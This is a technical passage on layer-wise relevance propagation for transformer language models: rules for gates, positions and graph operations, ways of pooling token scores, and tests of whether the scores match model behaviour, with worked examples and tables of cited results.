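Suppose the gate's input is 2, so the gate is 1.76, and the other factor is 3, which makes the product 5.28. If the gate is held constant (signal-take-all), the other factor receives all 5.28. With halving, each factor receives 2.64, and the gate's half passes through the SiLU to $W_g x$ unchanged. Both rules conserve relevance, but removing either factor would reduce the product by the full 5.28. Signal-take-all therefore gives the right value for the other factor and nothing for the gate, while halving gives each factor 2.64 too little. As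 with the product $x_1 x_2$ in the first section, no additive model can be right in every case.

The gates of recurrent networks usually use the logistic sigmoid, which returns 0.5 for an input of zero. Sending relevance through such a gate causes the same problem as sending it through the softmax, and holding the gate constant avoids it. The SiLU in Llama returns zero for an input of zero, so halving the relevance does not cause this problem there.

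The result of halving also depends on how the program groups its multiplications. When three factors are multiplied, Achtibat and colleagues give each a third of the relevance. If a program instead computes $(ab)c$ in two steps and halves the relevance at each, $c$ receives a half, and $a$ and $b$ receive a quarter each. This is another case where the inputs to identical functions receive different relevances.

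Some models add a further gate, in which a small routing network selects which of several feed-forward networks, called experts, process a token. The model multiplies each selected expert's output by a softmax weight. If we hold these weights constant, the explanation covers what the experts computed but not why the router selected them.

### The whole network as a matrix

If we hold the attention weights, gates, activation ratios and denominators constant, every operation in the transformer is linear. If there are also no biases, the network's final vector $y$, from which it computes the logits, is

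$$y = \sum_t J_t\,x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $J_t$ is a matrix. This matrix is the Jacobian, the table of all derivatives of $y$ with respect to $x_t$, computed with the fixed parts detached. Golden (2025) linearises language models with such detached Jacobians. A logit is the product of $y$ and a vector $u$ that belongs to one word of the vocabulary, so the LRP relevance of token $t$ under the same choices is $u^\top J_t\,x_t$. The matrices contain more than the relevances because they serve for every word of the vocabulary at once.

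The equation reproduces the network's output exactly for one text, but its matrices change with every text. With AttnLRP, the equation doesn't match the output even for that one text unless we add a constant for the relevance that the softmax does not pass back.

ALTI-Logit, another method that Arras and colleagues examine, also holds the attention weights and the standard deviations constant, but it does not trace the logit back through the feed-forward networks. It divides the logit into one share for each input token and one for each feed-forward layer. This avoids linearising those layers, but the tokens get no credit for what the layers computed from them.

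*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses modified Jacobians for networks that forecast time series. It computes the relevance of each past value by multiplying the value's size by the modified gradient of the forecast with respect to that value.

### Relevance for positions

Attention treats its input as a set, so a transformer needs extra information about the order of the tokens. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues argue in *Revisiting LRP* (2025) that earlier methods leave out the relevance of this information. Their method, PA-LRP, redefines the input as pairs of a token and its position.

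The simplest case is a model that adds a position vector $P_i$ to the embedding $E_i$ before the first block. PA-LRP divides the relevance of the sum $z_i$ with the epsilon rule, separately for each dimension:

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\,R(z_i)$$

If one dimension has an embedding value of 3, a position value of −1 and a relevance of 2, the token receives 3 and the position −1. A method that keeps only the token's part loses the −1, so the relevances no longer add up to the score. The rule is the same whether the model learned its position vectors or computes them from sines and cosines, because either kind is fixed when it is added to the embeddings.

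Llama and many other recent models use rotary encodings instead. In every layer, they rotate each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. PA-LRP treats the rotation as one factor in a product and gives it half of the relevance of the rotated query and key:

$$R(\text{rotation}_i) = \tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde q_i) + \tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde k_i)$$

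where the tilde marks the vectors after rotation. This is possible only if relevance reaches the queries and keys, as in AttnLRP. With fixed attention weights, rotary positions would always have a relevance of zero.

The rule for rotations is harder to justify than the one for added vectors. It assigns half of the relevance even to a rotation by zero degrees, which changes nothing. Halving the relevance uses zero as the baseline for each factor, but replacing the rotation matrix with zeros would erase the query or key. Removing only the position information would leave the query and key unrotated, which corresponds to a baseline of the identity matrix.

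Bakish and colleagues prove that their rules conserve relevance, but their last step breaks this property. It scores each token by adding up only the positive relevances of its embedding and of its position in every layer. These scores can't represent evidence against a prediction and generally don't add up to the explained score, so they are no longer coefficients of the surrogate over token presence.

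### Rules for operations instead of layers

New architectures keep combining these operations in new ways, so existing software has to be updated. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) report in *Always Keep Your Promises* that the AttnLRP software supports only a short list of model families and needs a modified copy of each model. Their alternative, DynamicLRP, works on the computation graph, the record of elementary operations that a deep learning library keeps to compute gradients. It has rules for 47 operations, such as addition, matrix multiplication and softmax. In 15 models for text, images and audio, these rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 operations without model-specific code.

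The main obstacle is that the graph stores only the values used to compute the gradient. For a sum $c = a + b$, both slopes are 1, so the library does not keep $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division with a placeholder called a promise. The program continues towards the input until it finds an operation whose output it can recover, recalculates $a$ and $b$ from there, and passes the postponed relevance down the same path. Residual connections can leave two such searches waiting for each other, in which case the program lets a search run ahead. The number of calculations still grows no faster with network size than in an ordinary backward pass.

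For sums, Lee and Millan Arias propose to divide relevance by absolute size:

$$R_a = \frac{|a|}{|a| + |b|}\,R_c, \qquad R_b = \frac{|b|}{|a| + |b|}\,R_c$$

Bach and colleagues used this formula to show that conservation alone is not enough, because the formula treats a term that lowers the sum as if it raised it. Every transformer block has two residual additions, so the problem can affect the result throughout the network.

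Even when the software covers every operation, the user still has to decide what to hold constant. Lee and Millan Arias used the AttnLRP rules for one language model, Flan-T5. For a vision transformer, they skipped the softmax and sent relevance only through the values, which amounts to holding the attention weights fixed. The software can apply either choice to a new architecture.

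## Turning coefficients into token scores

The backward pass gives one relevance for every number in the input, but a reader wants one for every token. Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, represents each token by 2,048 numbers, so a ten-token sentence has 20,480 relevances. Reducing them to ten scores involves several choices, and some of these choices can change which token ranks first.

### Adding up the embedding dimensions

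Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, were the first to apply LRP to text. They add up the relevances of a word's embedding dimensions and keep the signs:

$$R_t = \sum_d x_{t,d}\,\rho_{t,d}$$

Summing the relevances that belong to token $t$ gives its coefficient in the surrogate model whose inputs indicate which tokens are present. Each relevance is counted in exactly one token's sum, so the total doesn't change. If the rules conserve relevance and the network has no biases, the token scores add up to the score being explained.

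Other ways of pooling discard the signs. One adds up the absolute values of the relevances. Another ignores the input values and measures the size of the coefficients, either as the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm) or as the sum of their squares (the squared L2 norm). Suppose a text has two tokens with two embedding dimensions each, and the explained score is 2.5:

| | Token A | Token B | Total |
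|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, −2) | (2, 1) | |
| Coefficients | (3, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | |
| Relevances | (3, −2) | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| Signed sum | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum of absolute relevances | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| L1 norm of the coefficients | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Squared L2 norm of the coefficients | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

The signed sum ranks B first and is the only one that adds up to the explained score. The other three rank A first.

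The signed sum is how much the surrogate's output falls when we delete the token. The L2 norm of the coefficients is more useful for judging the effect of replacing the token with another word. It is the most the output can change when the embedding moves by a distance of 1. The norm is 3.2 for A and 0.7 for B, so replacing A with a similar word could matter more than deleting it.

The sum of absolute relevances is harder to interpret because it depends on the axes of the embedding space. We can rotate all embeddings and adjust the first layer's weights so that the network still computes the same function. If the rotation places A's embedding along a single axis, A's relevances under the basic rule become 1 and 0, and their absolute sum falls from 5 to 1. The signed sum is 1 for every rotation.

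*Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (Gholizadeh and Zhou, 2021) points out that with plain gradients, adding up a token's partial derivatives makes little sense, so users take a norm instead and lose the distinction between evidence for and against a class. In one newsgroup post that Arras and colleagues examined in 2016, LRP gave the word "ride" a strongly negative score whenever they explained a class other than motorcycles. The squared gradient norm gave it a positive score, as it does for any word with a nonzero gradient.

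Even a signed sum loses information, because positive and negative relevance values cancel across dimensions. Arras and colleagues also represented each document as a single vector, a weighted sum of its word embeddings. When they multiplied each embedding value by its own relevance, documents on different topics formed more clearly separated clusters than when they used one pooled score per word.

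### One logit or a difference of two

A token's score also depends on which output we explain. In a language model, a single logit is often a poor choice, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. So part of a logit may be unrelated to why the model gave one word a higher probability than another.

For their comparison of methods on language models, Arras and colleagues explained the difference between two logits. They used over 28,000 sentences from Wikipedia in which the model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. Every sentence has at least one noun of the wrong number between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". Suppose the token scores for this sentence are:

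| Token | Score for "are" | Score for "is" | Score for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| cabinet | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| all others | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

"Cabinet" has a positive score when we explain the logit of "are" alone, perhaps because any noun makes a verb more likely, but a negative score when we explain the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The total of 0.5 for this difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two words' probabilities, so the model gives "are" about 1.6 times the probability of "is".

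If the output layer uses the basic rule, we can obtain the last column by subtracting the second from the first, because the rest of the backward pass is linear in the relevances it receives. The scores still depend on which alternative we choose. Comparing "are" with "were" would produce scores for tense, and "keys" might then score close to zero.

### Word pieces and special tokens

If a word consists of several tokens, scoring the whole word requires another pooling step. In the benchmark of Arras and colleagues, the subject took up more than one token in about 15% of the sentences for GPT-2 and about 3% for BERT.

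Summing the signed scores of a word's pieces gives the drop in the surrogate's output when the whole word is removed, and it preserves the total score. Averaging them does neither. If a word's three pieces have scores of 0.5, 0.9 and −0.2, their sum is 1.2 but their average is 0.4, which would rank the word below an undivided word with a score of 0.6. As Arras and colleagues note, the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm of the gradient can also be summed over pieces. The ordinary L2 norm cannot, since pieces with norms of 3 and 4 have a joint norm of 5 rather than 7.

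Models also add tokens to the text, such as a start marker or a separator between sentences, and these often receive a lot of attention. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the first token receives the largest attention weight in 98% of the attention heads of LLaMA and some other models. A head's weights must sum to one, so even a head with nothing useful to retrieve has to assign weight to some token.

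A token can have a high attention weight and still receive little relevance. If we hold the attention weights constant, a start token with a value vector near zero receives almost no relevance, even when it draws attention away from other tokens. Other methods give the start token a high score. Arras and colleagues found that ALTI-Logit did this in heatmaps for Llama-3.2-1B, while AttnLRP concentrated relevance on the subject of the verb.

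Some researchers omit tokens that don't correspond to actual input, such as the start token. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), which introduced an LRP-based method for transformers, does this. The heatmap becomes easier to read, but a large score on a start token may be correct. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that removing the start token can substantially degrade a model that learned to rely on it.

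A reasonable compromise is to add the special tokens' relevance to the surrogate's constant. In a left-to-right model, the start token can attend only to itself, so its vectors are the same in every text. Adding its relevance to the constant preserves the total and shows readers how much of the score the visible words do not explain.

### Rescaling for display

Heatmaps of text usually show positive scores in red and negative ones in blue. To choose the shades, a program often divides each score by the largest absolute score in the text. A text with scores of 1 and 1.5 then looks the same as one with scores of 0.01 and 0.015, so readers can compare words within a heatmap but not between heatmaps.

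Mapping the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1 distorts signed scores because it moves the zero point. Scores of −2, 0 and 2 become 0, 0.5 and 1. The token with no relevance seems half as important as the top token, and the token that opposed the prediction seems irrelevant.

Rescaling can also happen during the backward pass. In *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, Song, Cui and colleagues (2024) keep only the relevance from attention heads that follow certain grammatical relations or attend to a fixed relative position, then multiply it by a factor that restores the layer's total. We can no longer use that total to check whether the explanation accounts for the whole score, because it would be the same however much relevance the discarded heads had received.

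### Using token scores to reduce hallucination

Token scores normally explain an existing output. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses them to change the output while the model generates it. The paper studies models that answer questions about images or sounds and sometimes hallucinate, meaning they describe things that are not there. An encoder turns the image or sound into tokens, which the language model processes together with the question's tokens, so LRP can score both.

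Their method is called LIME, although it has nothing to do with the regression method of the same name. For each new output token, it computes token scores $R_i$ for that token's logit with AttnLRP and converts them into shares:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{R_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is 0.1, and the sum includes all image and text tokens. The program then adjusts the attention layers' keys and values to minimise

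$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} \log s_i + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $P$ is the set of image or sound tokens. The first term rewards larger shares for these tokens. The second penalises changes to the model's probabilities for the next token, so that the text stays fluent. After seven gradient steps, the model generates the token and the program discards the adjustments. The model's weights never change.

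LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. When the model wrote captions, the proportion of sentences that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 52% to 42.7%. The captions also mentioned 72% of the objects that were present, down from 75.2%, so some of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects.

To find out whether the choice of tokens mattered, Allouche and Keshet changed the target of the optimisation and kept everything else the same. They used only questions about objects that were present:

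| Tokens whose relevance the program changed | Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 83.2% |
| Random tokens | up | 83.4% |
| All image tokens | up | 90.4% |
| All image tokens | down | 82.7% |
| Tokens showing the object | up | 92.1% |
| Tokens showing the object | down | 79.8% |

The random tokens rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the keys and values would help. However, the correct answer to all these questions is "yes", so a method that only made the model say "yes" more often would also score well. This explanation is unlikely, because accuracy also rose on the full benchmark, which includes questions about absent objects.

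Allouche and Keshet argue that their method can only move relevance between tokens because LRP conserves the total, but AttnLRP conserves it only approximately. Their method also made generation take 9.4 times as long as usual. MemVR, a competing method that does not use relevance, slowed generation by only 4% and reached an average accuracy of 86.9% on the same questions.

### Inputs that only cancel noise

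One objection to token scores also applies to the simplest linear model. Suppose $x_1$ is a signal plus noise, $x_2$ is the same noise alone, and the correct answer depends only on the signal. The best model is then

$$f = x_1 - x_2$$

It gives $x_2$ as large a weight as $x_1$, although $x_2$ by itself contains no information about the answer. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 5, the inputs are 6 and 5, and LRP returns relevances of 6 and −5.

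Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, raised this problem for models that predict mental states from brain recordings. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate only needs accurate predictions, and its weights may be largest where it measures noise. Such weights could mislead a surgeon who needs to know where a brain function originates before deciding which tissue to remove.

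Suppressors do not require a perfect copy of the noise. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider two inputs with correlated noise, only one of which contains the signal. The best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $c$ is the correlation and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise. The weight of the uninformative input can therefore be many times larger than that of the informative one. In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model still uses age to correct the measurement.

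Haufe and colleagues conclude that a nonzero score does not establish that an input is statistically associated with the answer. They cite a proof by Kindermans and colleagues that, for a linear model, LRP reduces to the model's weights. Strictly, this result applies to the propagation coefficients and not the relevances, but a suppressor generally receives a nonzero value in both cases. According to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), keeping only the highest scores does not solve the problem, because a suppressor can be among them.

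The usual reply is that the score describes the model, not the data. If we set $x_2$ to zero and leave $x_1$ at 6, the output rises from 1 to 6, as the relevance of −5 predicts. The mistake is to conclude that $x_2$ is related to the answer. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend a similar distinction for Shapley values in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, arguing that the right choice depends on the application. Someone refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model responded to, while a biologist looking for genes involved in a disease wants to learn about the data.

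This reply is correct for $f = x_1 - x_2$, but it leaves open what it means for a model to "use" an input. In the data, the noise always changes both inputs together, so the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues apply this point to a hiring model with a weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be discriminating, or it may be removing the attribute's influence from another input, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

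A positive score does not generally imply that raising the input raises the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves this for a broad class of methods. LRP does not always satisfy the theorem's conditions, but its scores for embeddings have the same limitation. An embedding number of −2 with a coefficient of −3 has a relevance of (−2) × (−3) = 6, yet raising that number lowers the surrogate's output.

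To get scores about the data, a user needs a method that uses the data. One is PatternAttribution, a variant of deep Taylor decomposition that Kindermans and colleagues introduced in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017). As *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) describes, it learns a signal direction, called a pattern, for each neuron from the training data and looks for the root point along that direction. In the example, the output varies with $x_1$ but not with $x_2$, so the pattern is (1, 0). Moving from (6, 5) against this direction brings the output to zero at (5, 5). The difference between the two points is (1, 0), and multiplying it by the weights gives a relevance of 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for the suppressor, $x_2$.

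Removing it does not always help. If the sensor that measures $x_2$ fails and returns zero, the model's output will be wrong by 5. An engineer looking for such weaknesses needs the original score of −5.

### Words that only act together

Another objection is that token scores treat each token separately, even though some words have an effect only in combination. Gholizadeh and Zhou note that LRP cannot separate the effect of individual words from the joint effect of a phrase.

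Suppose a sentiment classifier returns 2 for "good", 0 for "not", −1 for "not good" and 0 for an empty text. An explanation of "not good" might give "not" a score of −3 and "good" a score of 2. A second classifier that assigns −3 to every "not" and 2 to every "good" could have the same explanation. But for "not" alone, the first classifier returns 0 and the second returns −3, so two classifiers can have identical token scores for a text even though they treat "not" differently.

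We can measure the missing quantity by running the first classifier on all four texts:

$$f(\text{not good}) - f(\text{not}) - f(\text{good}) + f(\text{empty}) = -1 - 0 - 2 + 0 = -3$$

The result would be zero for the second classifier. If we only want to know how much the phrase contributed, we can add its two scores, which gives the correct value of −1. This requires knowing in advance which words belong together.

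Higher-order versions of LRP score combinations of tokens instead. BiLRP is a version for models that compare two texts. Such a model turns each text into a vector $\phi$ and computes the similarity as a dot product:

$$s(x, x') = \sum_k \phi_k(x)\,\phi_k(x')$$

BiLRP explains each entry $\phi_k$ separately in both texts. It then multiplies the resulting token scores and adds up the products:

$$R_{ij} = \sum_k R_i^{(k)}\,R_j'^{(k)}$$

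Here $i$ is a token of the first text and $j$ a token of the second. Suppose we compare "red car" with "fast car", and the vectors have one entry for colour and one for vehicles. In the first text, "red" contributes 1 to the colour entry and "car" contributes 3 to the vehicle entry. In the second, "fast" contributes 0.5 and "car" 1.5, both to the vehicle entry. The similarity is $1 \times 0 + 3 \times 2 = 6$, and the pairs divide it as follows:

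| | fast | car |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0 | 0 |
| car | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Ordinary token scores would give "car" in the first text all 6 points, without showing which words it matched. Pair scores show the matches, and they add up to the similarity if relevance is conserved for each entry of the text vectors. Computing them requires a backward pass for every vector entry in each text.

*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) tests BiLRP on a task where the correct pairs are known, because the similarity depends only on nouns that occur in both texts. The average cosine similarity to the true pair scores, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.67 for scores taken directly from the token embeddings, and 0.62 for a method based on second derivatives.

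BiLRP scores pairs of words across two texts, so it does not solve the problem of "not good", where both words are in the same text. For a single text, one can score each path through the network separately. A token's score is the sum of the scores of all paths that start at it. One path might start at "not", pass through the vector of "good" in the next layer and continue to the output. A score of −3 on this path would show that "not" acted by changing the representation of "good", which the token score of −3 does not show.

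In a transformer with twelve blocks where every token attends to every other, a ten-token text has $10^{12}$ paths to a single output position, so in practice a user has to select or group paths. A path score also depends on what the backward pass holds constant. If it holds the attention weights constant, the path from "not" through "good" keeps its −3 in the surrogate even when "good" is missing, although the classifier would then return 0.

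## Tests of whether the scores match the model's behaviour

We could check the earlier small examples by hand, but for a real network researchers need experiments, which differ in what they can show.

### What each test can show

The most direct test deletes tokens and runs the network again. It checks the surrogate over token presence, which predicts that removing a set of tokens $S$ lowers the explained score by the sum of their relevances:

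$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}) \approx \sum_{t \in S} R_t$$

If $S$ contains a single token, the left-hand side is that token's leave-one-out effect.

Patching changes activations inside the network. A program runs the network on two inputs, copies an activation from the second run into the first, and records how the output changes. This checks a surrogate over activations, which has the same form as the surrogate over input values:

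$$f(a') - f(a) \approx \sum_i \rho_i\,(a'_i - a_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the original activation and $a'_i$ is its replacement. If every replacement is zero, the right-hand side equals minus the sum of the relevances, so deleting a token by zeroing its embedding is a special case of patching.

Researchers can also mark the words that ought to matter and check whether these words get the highest scores. This tests whether the scores match people's expectations, so a correct explanation would fail if the model reached its answer in another way. Finally, researchers can replace trained weights with random ones and see whether the scores change. This only shows whether the scores depend on those weights.

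Most of the results below are rankings or correlations, which would not change if we doubled every relevance score. They are therefore weak evidence of whether removing a token with a relevance of 2 lowers the model's output score by 2.

### Deleting words from newsgroup posts

In 2016, Arras and colleagues ran the first deletion test of LRP on text. Their network sorted newsgroup posts into twenty topics, and they used the epsilon rule to score each word's relevance to the post's true topic. They deleted a word by setting its embedding to zero. They divided the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 tokens into two groups.

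For posts that the network had classified correctly, they deleted the words with the highest scores first and recorded how fast accuracy fell. For misclassified posts, they deleted the words with the lowest scores first, since these counted against the true topic, and recorded how fast accuracy rose. They compared LRP with the squared norm of the gradient and with random deletion.

LRP produced the steepest fall in the first experiment and the steepest rise in the second. The gradient norm also found important words in the first experiment, though less reliably than LRP. In the second, deleting the words with the smallest gradients helped less than deleting words at random. That result follows largely from the design, so the first experiment is the fairer comparison. A squared norm can't be negative, so its lowest scores belong to words with little influence, while the lowest LRP scores belong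 to words that oppose the true topic.

The network was also much simpler than a transformer, with one convolutional layer that covered two neighbouring words at a time, one max-pooling layer and one linear layer. Relevance therefore passed through few nonlinear steps. The basic rule is most likely to predict the effect of deleting words well in a network like this.

### Finding the subject of a verb

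In 2025, Arras and colleagues built a test for language models based on annotated evidence. It uses the verb-agreement sentences and the logit difference from the previous section. The expected evidence is the subject of each verb, such as "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet are", which a grammar parser identified. The researchers scored only the sentences in which the model preferred the correct verb form.

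Their main measures concern the rank of the subject. The reciprocal rank is 1 if a subject token has the highest score in the sentence, 1/2 if the best-placed subject token comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. The table gives the mean over all sentences:

| Model | Random scores | Gradient times input | Gradient norm | LRP, fixed attention weights | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
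| BERT base | 0.149 | 0.316 | 0.718 | 0.637 | 0.705 | – |
| BERT large | 0.149 | 0.249 | 0.551 | 0.521 | 0.580 | – |
| GPT-2 small | 0.360 | 0.353 | 0.551 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.808 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.360 | 0.408 | 0.546 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.326 | 0.407 | 0.366 | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.623 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.326 | 0.413 | 0.311 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.557 |

Both versions of LRP beat gradient times input on every model, usually by a wide margin, so the special rules for transformers make a real difference. On GPT-2 small, gradient times input did no better than random scores. No method was best on every model. AttnLRP led on both Llama models and ALTI-Logit on both GPT-2 models, while on BERT base the plain gradient norm was slightly ahead of AttnLRP.

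The subject can rank high even when most of the positive relevance falls on other words. Arras and colleagues also measured the fraction of positive relevance that fell on the subject. On Llama-3.2-1B, this fraction was 39% for AttnLRP and 13% for random scores. The highest fraction for any method and model was 41%.

Some of that relevance may be correct. In "These keys to the cabinet are", the word "these" also shows that the subject is plural. A model could use this word, and an accurate explanation would then score lower for giving it relevance. Another measure counted a token as correct if it was in the subject and had a positive score, or was outside the subject and had a zero or negative score. Both versions of LRP did worse than random on this measure. Arras and colleagues concluded that the measure is based on a false assumption, that tokens outside the subject must have zero or negative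 relevance. Their conclusion is plausible, but the benchmark can't confirm it because the annotations don't show how the models use the other words.

The result also depends on correct annotations. An earlier benchmark treated the first subject in the sentence as the correct one, even if it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small was about 0.60 in that benchmark and 0.81 in the corrected one. This difference is larger than the gap between AttnLRP and fixed attention weights on the same model.

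### Removing one token at a time

We have to change the input and run the model again to find out which version of LRP better matches the model's behaviour. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this for two BERT models that classify the sentiment of film reviews, one trained on the short texts of SST and the other on the full-length reviews of IMDB. For each token, the researchers blocked all attention to it and recorded how much the logit of the predicted class fell. They then correlated these leave-one-out effects with the tokens' LRP scores within each text and averaged the correlations over the texts.

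They also ran a deletion test, removing tokens one after another, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant. They summarised the model's output over each sequence of deletions. A good ranking should produce a large gap between the two summaries. For the long IMDB reviews, they removed tokens in blocks of 16.

| Scores | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDB |
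|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| LRP, fixed attention weights | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out effects | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On SST, holding the attention weights constant more than doubled the correlation. But even at 0.52, a linear fit explains only about a quarter of the variation, so anyone who reads a token's score as the effect of deleting that token will often be wrong.

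You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's error to its rule for the softmax. If all attention scores are similar, the weights are nearly equal and small changes reveal little about the effect of removing a token. To locate the error, they held the attention weights constant in only some of BERT's twelve layers. On SST, this gave a correlation of 0.55 for the last six layers, slightly better than for all twelve, and 0.29 for the first six.

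They conclude that the middle and later layers matter most, but the IMDB results fit this less well. The best correlation there, 0.30, came from fixing the weights in the first seven to nine layers, while fixing them only in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20. AttnLRP also both sends relevance through the softmax and halves the relevance that goes to the values, so the comparison can't show how much of the error comes from the softmax alone.

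On IMDB, however, both versions of LRP had about twice the deletion gap of the leave-one-out effects themselves. Repetition in the text could explain this. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", and either word is enough for a high score, both leave-one-out effects are zero, but removing both words lowers the score a lot. A method that gives both words positive relevance disagrees with the leave-one-out effects but ranks the words sensibly for a test that deletes many of them. Long reviews probably contain more repetition than short texts. A low correlation with leave-one-out effects is therefore a fault only if the user wants to know about single deletions.

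*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports a deletion test on larger models, using a backward pass that closely resembles AttnLRP. By default, the pass divides relevance among queries, keys, values and gates in the same proportions as AttnLRP and uses the same softmax rule. The test sets the embeddings of either the highest-scoring tokens or all the others to zero, then measures the probability of the correct next token. The combined score is high if the probability falls sharply in the first case and only slightly in the second.

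On factual sentences, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their method scored 28.1, Integrated Gradients scored 14.6, and gradient times input scored 8.7, almost the same as a random order at 8.6. On film reviews, their method scored 30.2 and the best alternative scored 11.9. On questions about a given passage, their method scored only slightly higher than averaging the attention weights (74.8 against 72.4). Their main comparison includes no version of LRP, so it doesn't show whether the method improves on AttnLRP.

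### Equivalent networks with different scores

As we saw, AttnLRP's scores for a product of three factors depend on how the program groups them. You and colleagues use this to prove that the rule can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. Their example is $x_1x_2x_3$ at the input (2, 3, 4), which equals 24:

| Order of calculation | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Relevance of $x_3$ |
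|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Setting any one of the inputs to zero lowers the product by 24, whatever order the network multiplies them in. Leave-one-out effects depend only on the function the network computes, so they are implementation-invariant, unlike AttnLRP's scores.

To see how much this matters in a trained network, You and colleagues used attention without a softmax. The output is then a product of three matrices, $QK^\top V$, and a program can multiply either pair first. They built both versions with the same weights and trained them to recognise handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. The two versions always gave the same answers, but the correlation between their AttnLRP scores was only 0.79. The scores also barely correlated with the leave-one-out effects of single pixels (0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other).

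Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both versions, yet their correlation with the leave-one-out effects was −0.37, so implementation invariance doesn't make a method accurate. In an ordinary transformer, a program can't regroup the two multiplications like this because the softmax comes between them. The experiment shows a weakness of the rule but doesn't measure the resulting error in an existing language model. You et al. suggest treating the whole attention calculation as one unit with its own rule, which would remove the dependence on the order of the multiplications inside it.

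### Replacing activations inside the model

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. Attribution patching estimates the result by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with the propagation coefficient $\rho$. Both estimates need only two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together.

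Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the two estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts. In a prompt such as "After Anna and Tom went to the shop, Anna gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Tom". The second prompt in each pair swaps the names. They used the difference between the two names' logits as the output.

They patched three kinds of activation. Besides the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers, they patched the residual stream, which is the running vector for each token that every layer adds to. The table shows the correlation with exact patching, first for gradients and then for RelP:

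| Model | Feed-forward (MLP) outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.753 / 0.968 | 0.979 / 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.671 / 0.884 | 0.961 / 0.982 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.740 / 0.853 | 0.461 / 0.965 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.728 / 0.898 | 0.981 / 0.986 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.695 / 0.874 | 0.879 / 0.903 |
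| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.684 / 0.922 | 0.933 / 0.965 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.391 / 0.769 | 0.942 / 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.230 / 0.549 | 0.395 / 0.569 |

RelP was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The most striking case was the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, where gradients had a correlation of 0.006 and RelP 0.956. Gradients already worked well for attention outputs in most models, so RelP had less room to improve on them. RelP's results were much weaker on Qwen2-7B, by far the largest model, than on the other models. With only one model of that size, we can't tell whether size was the reason.

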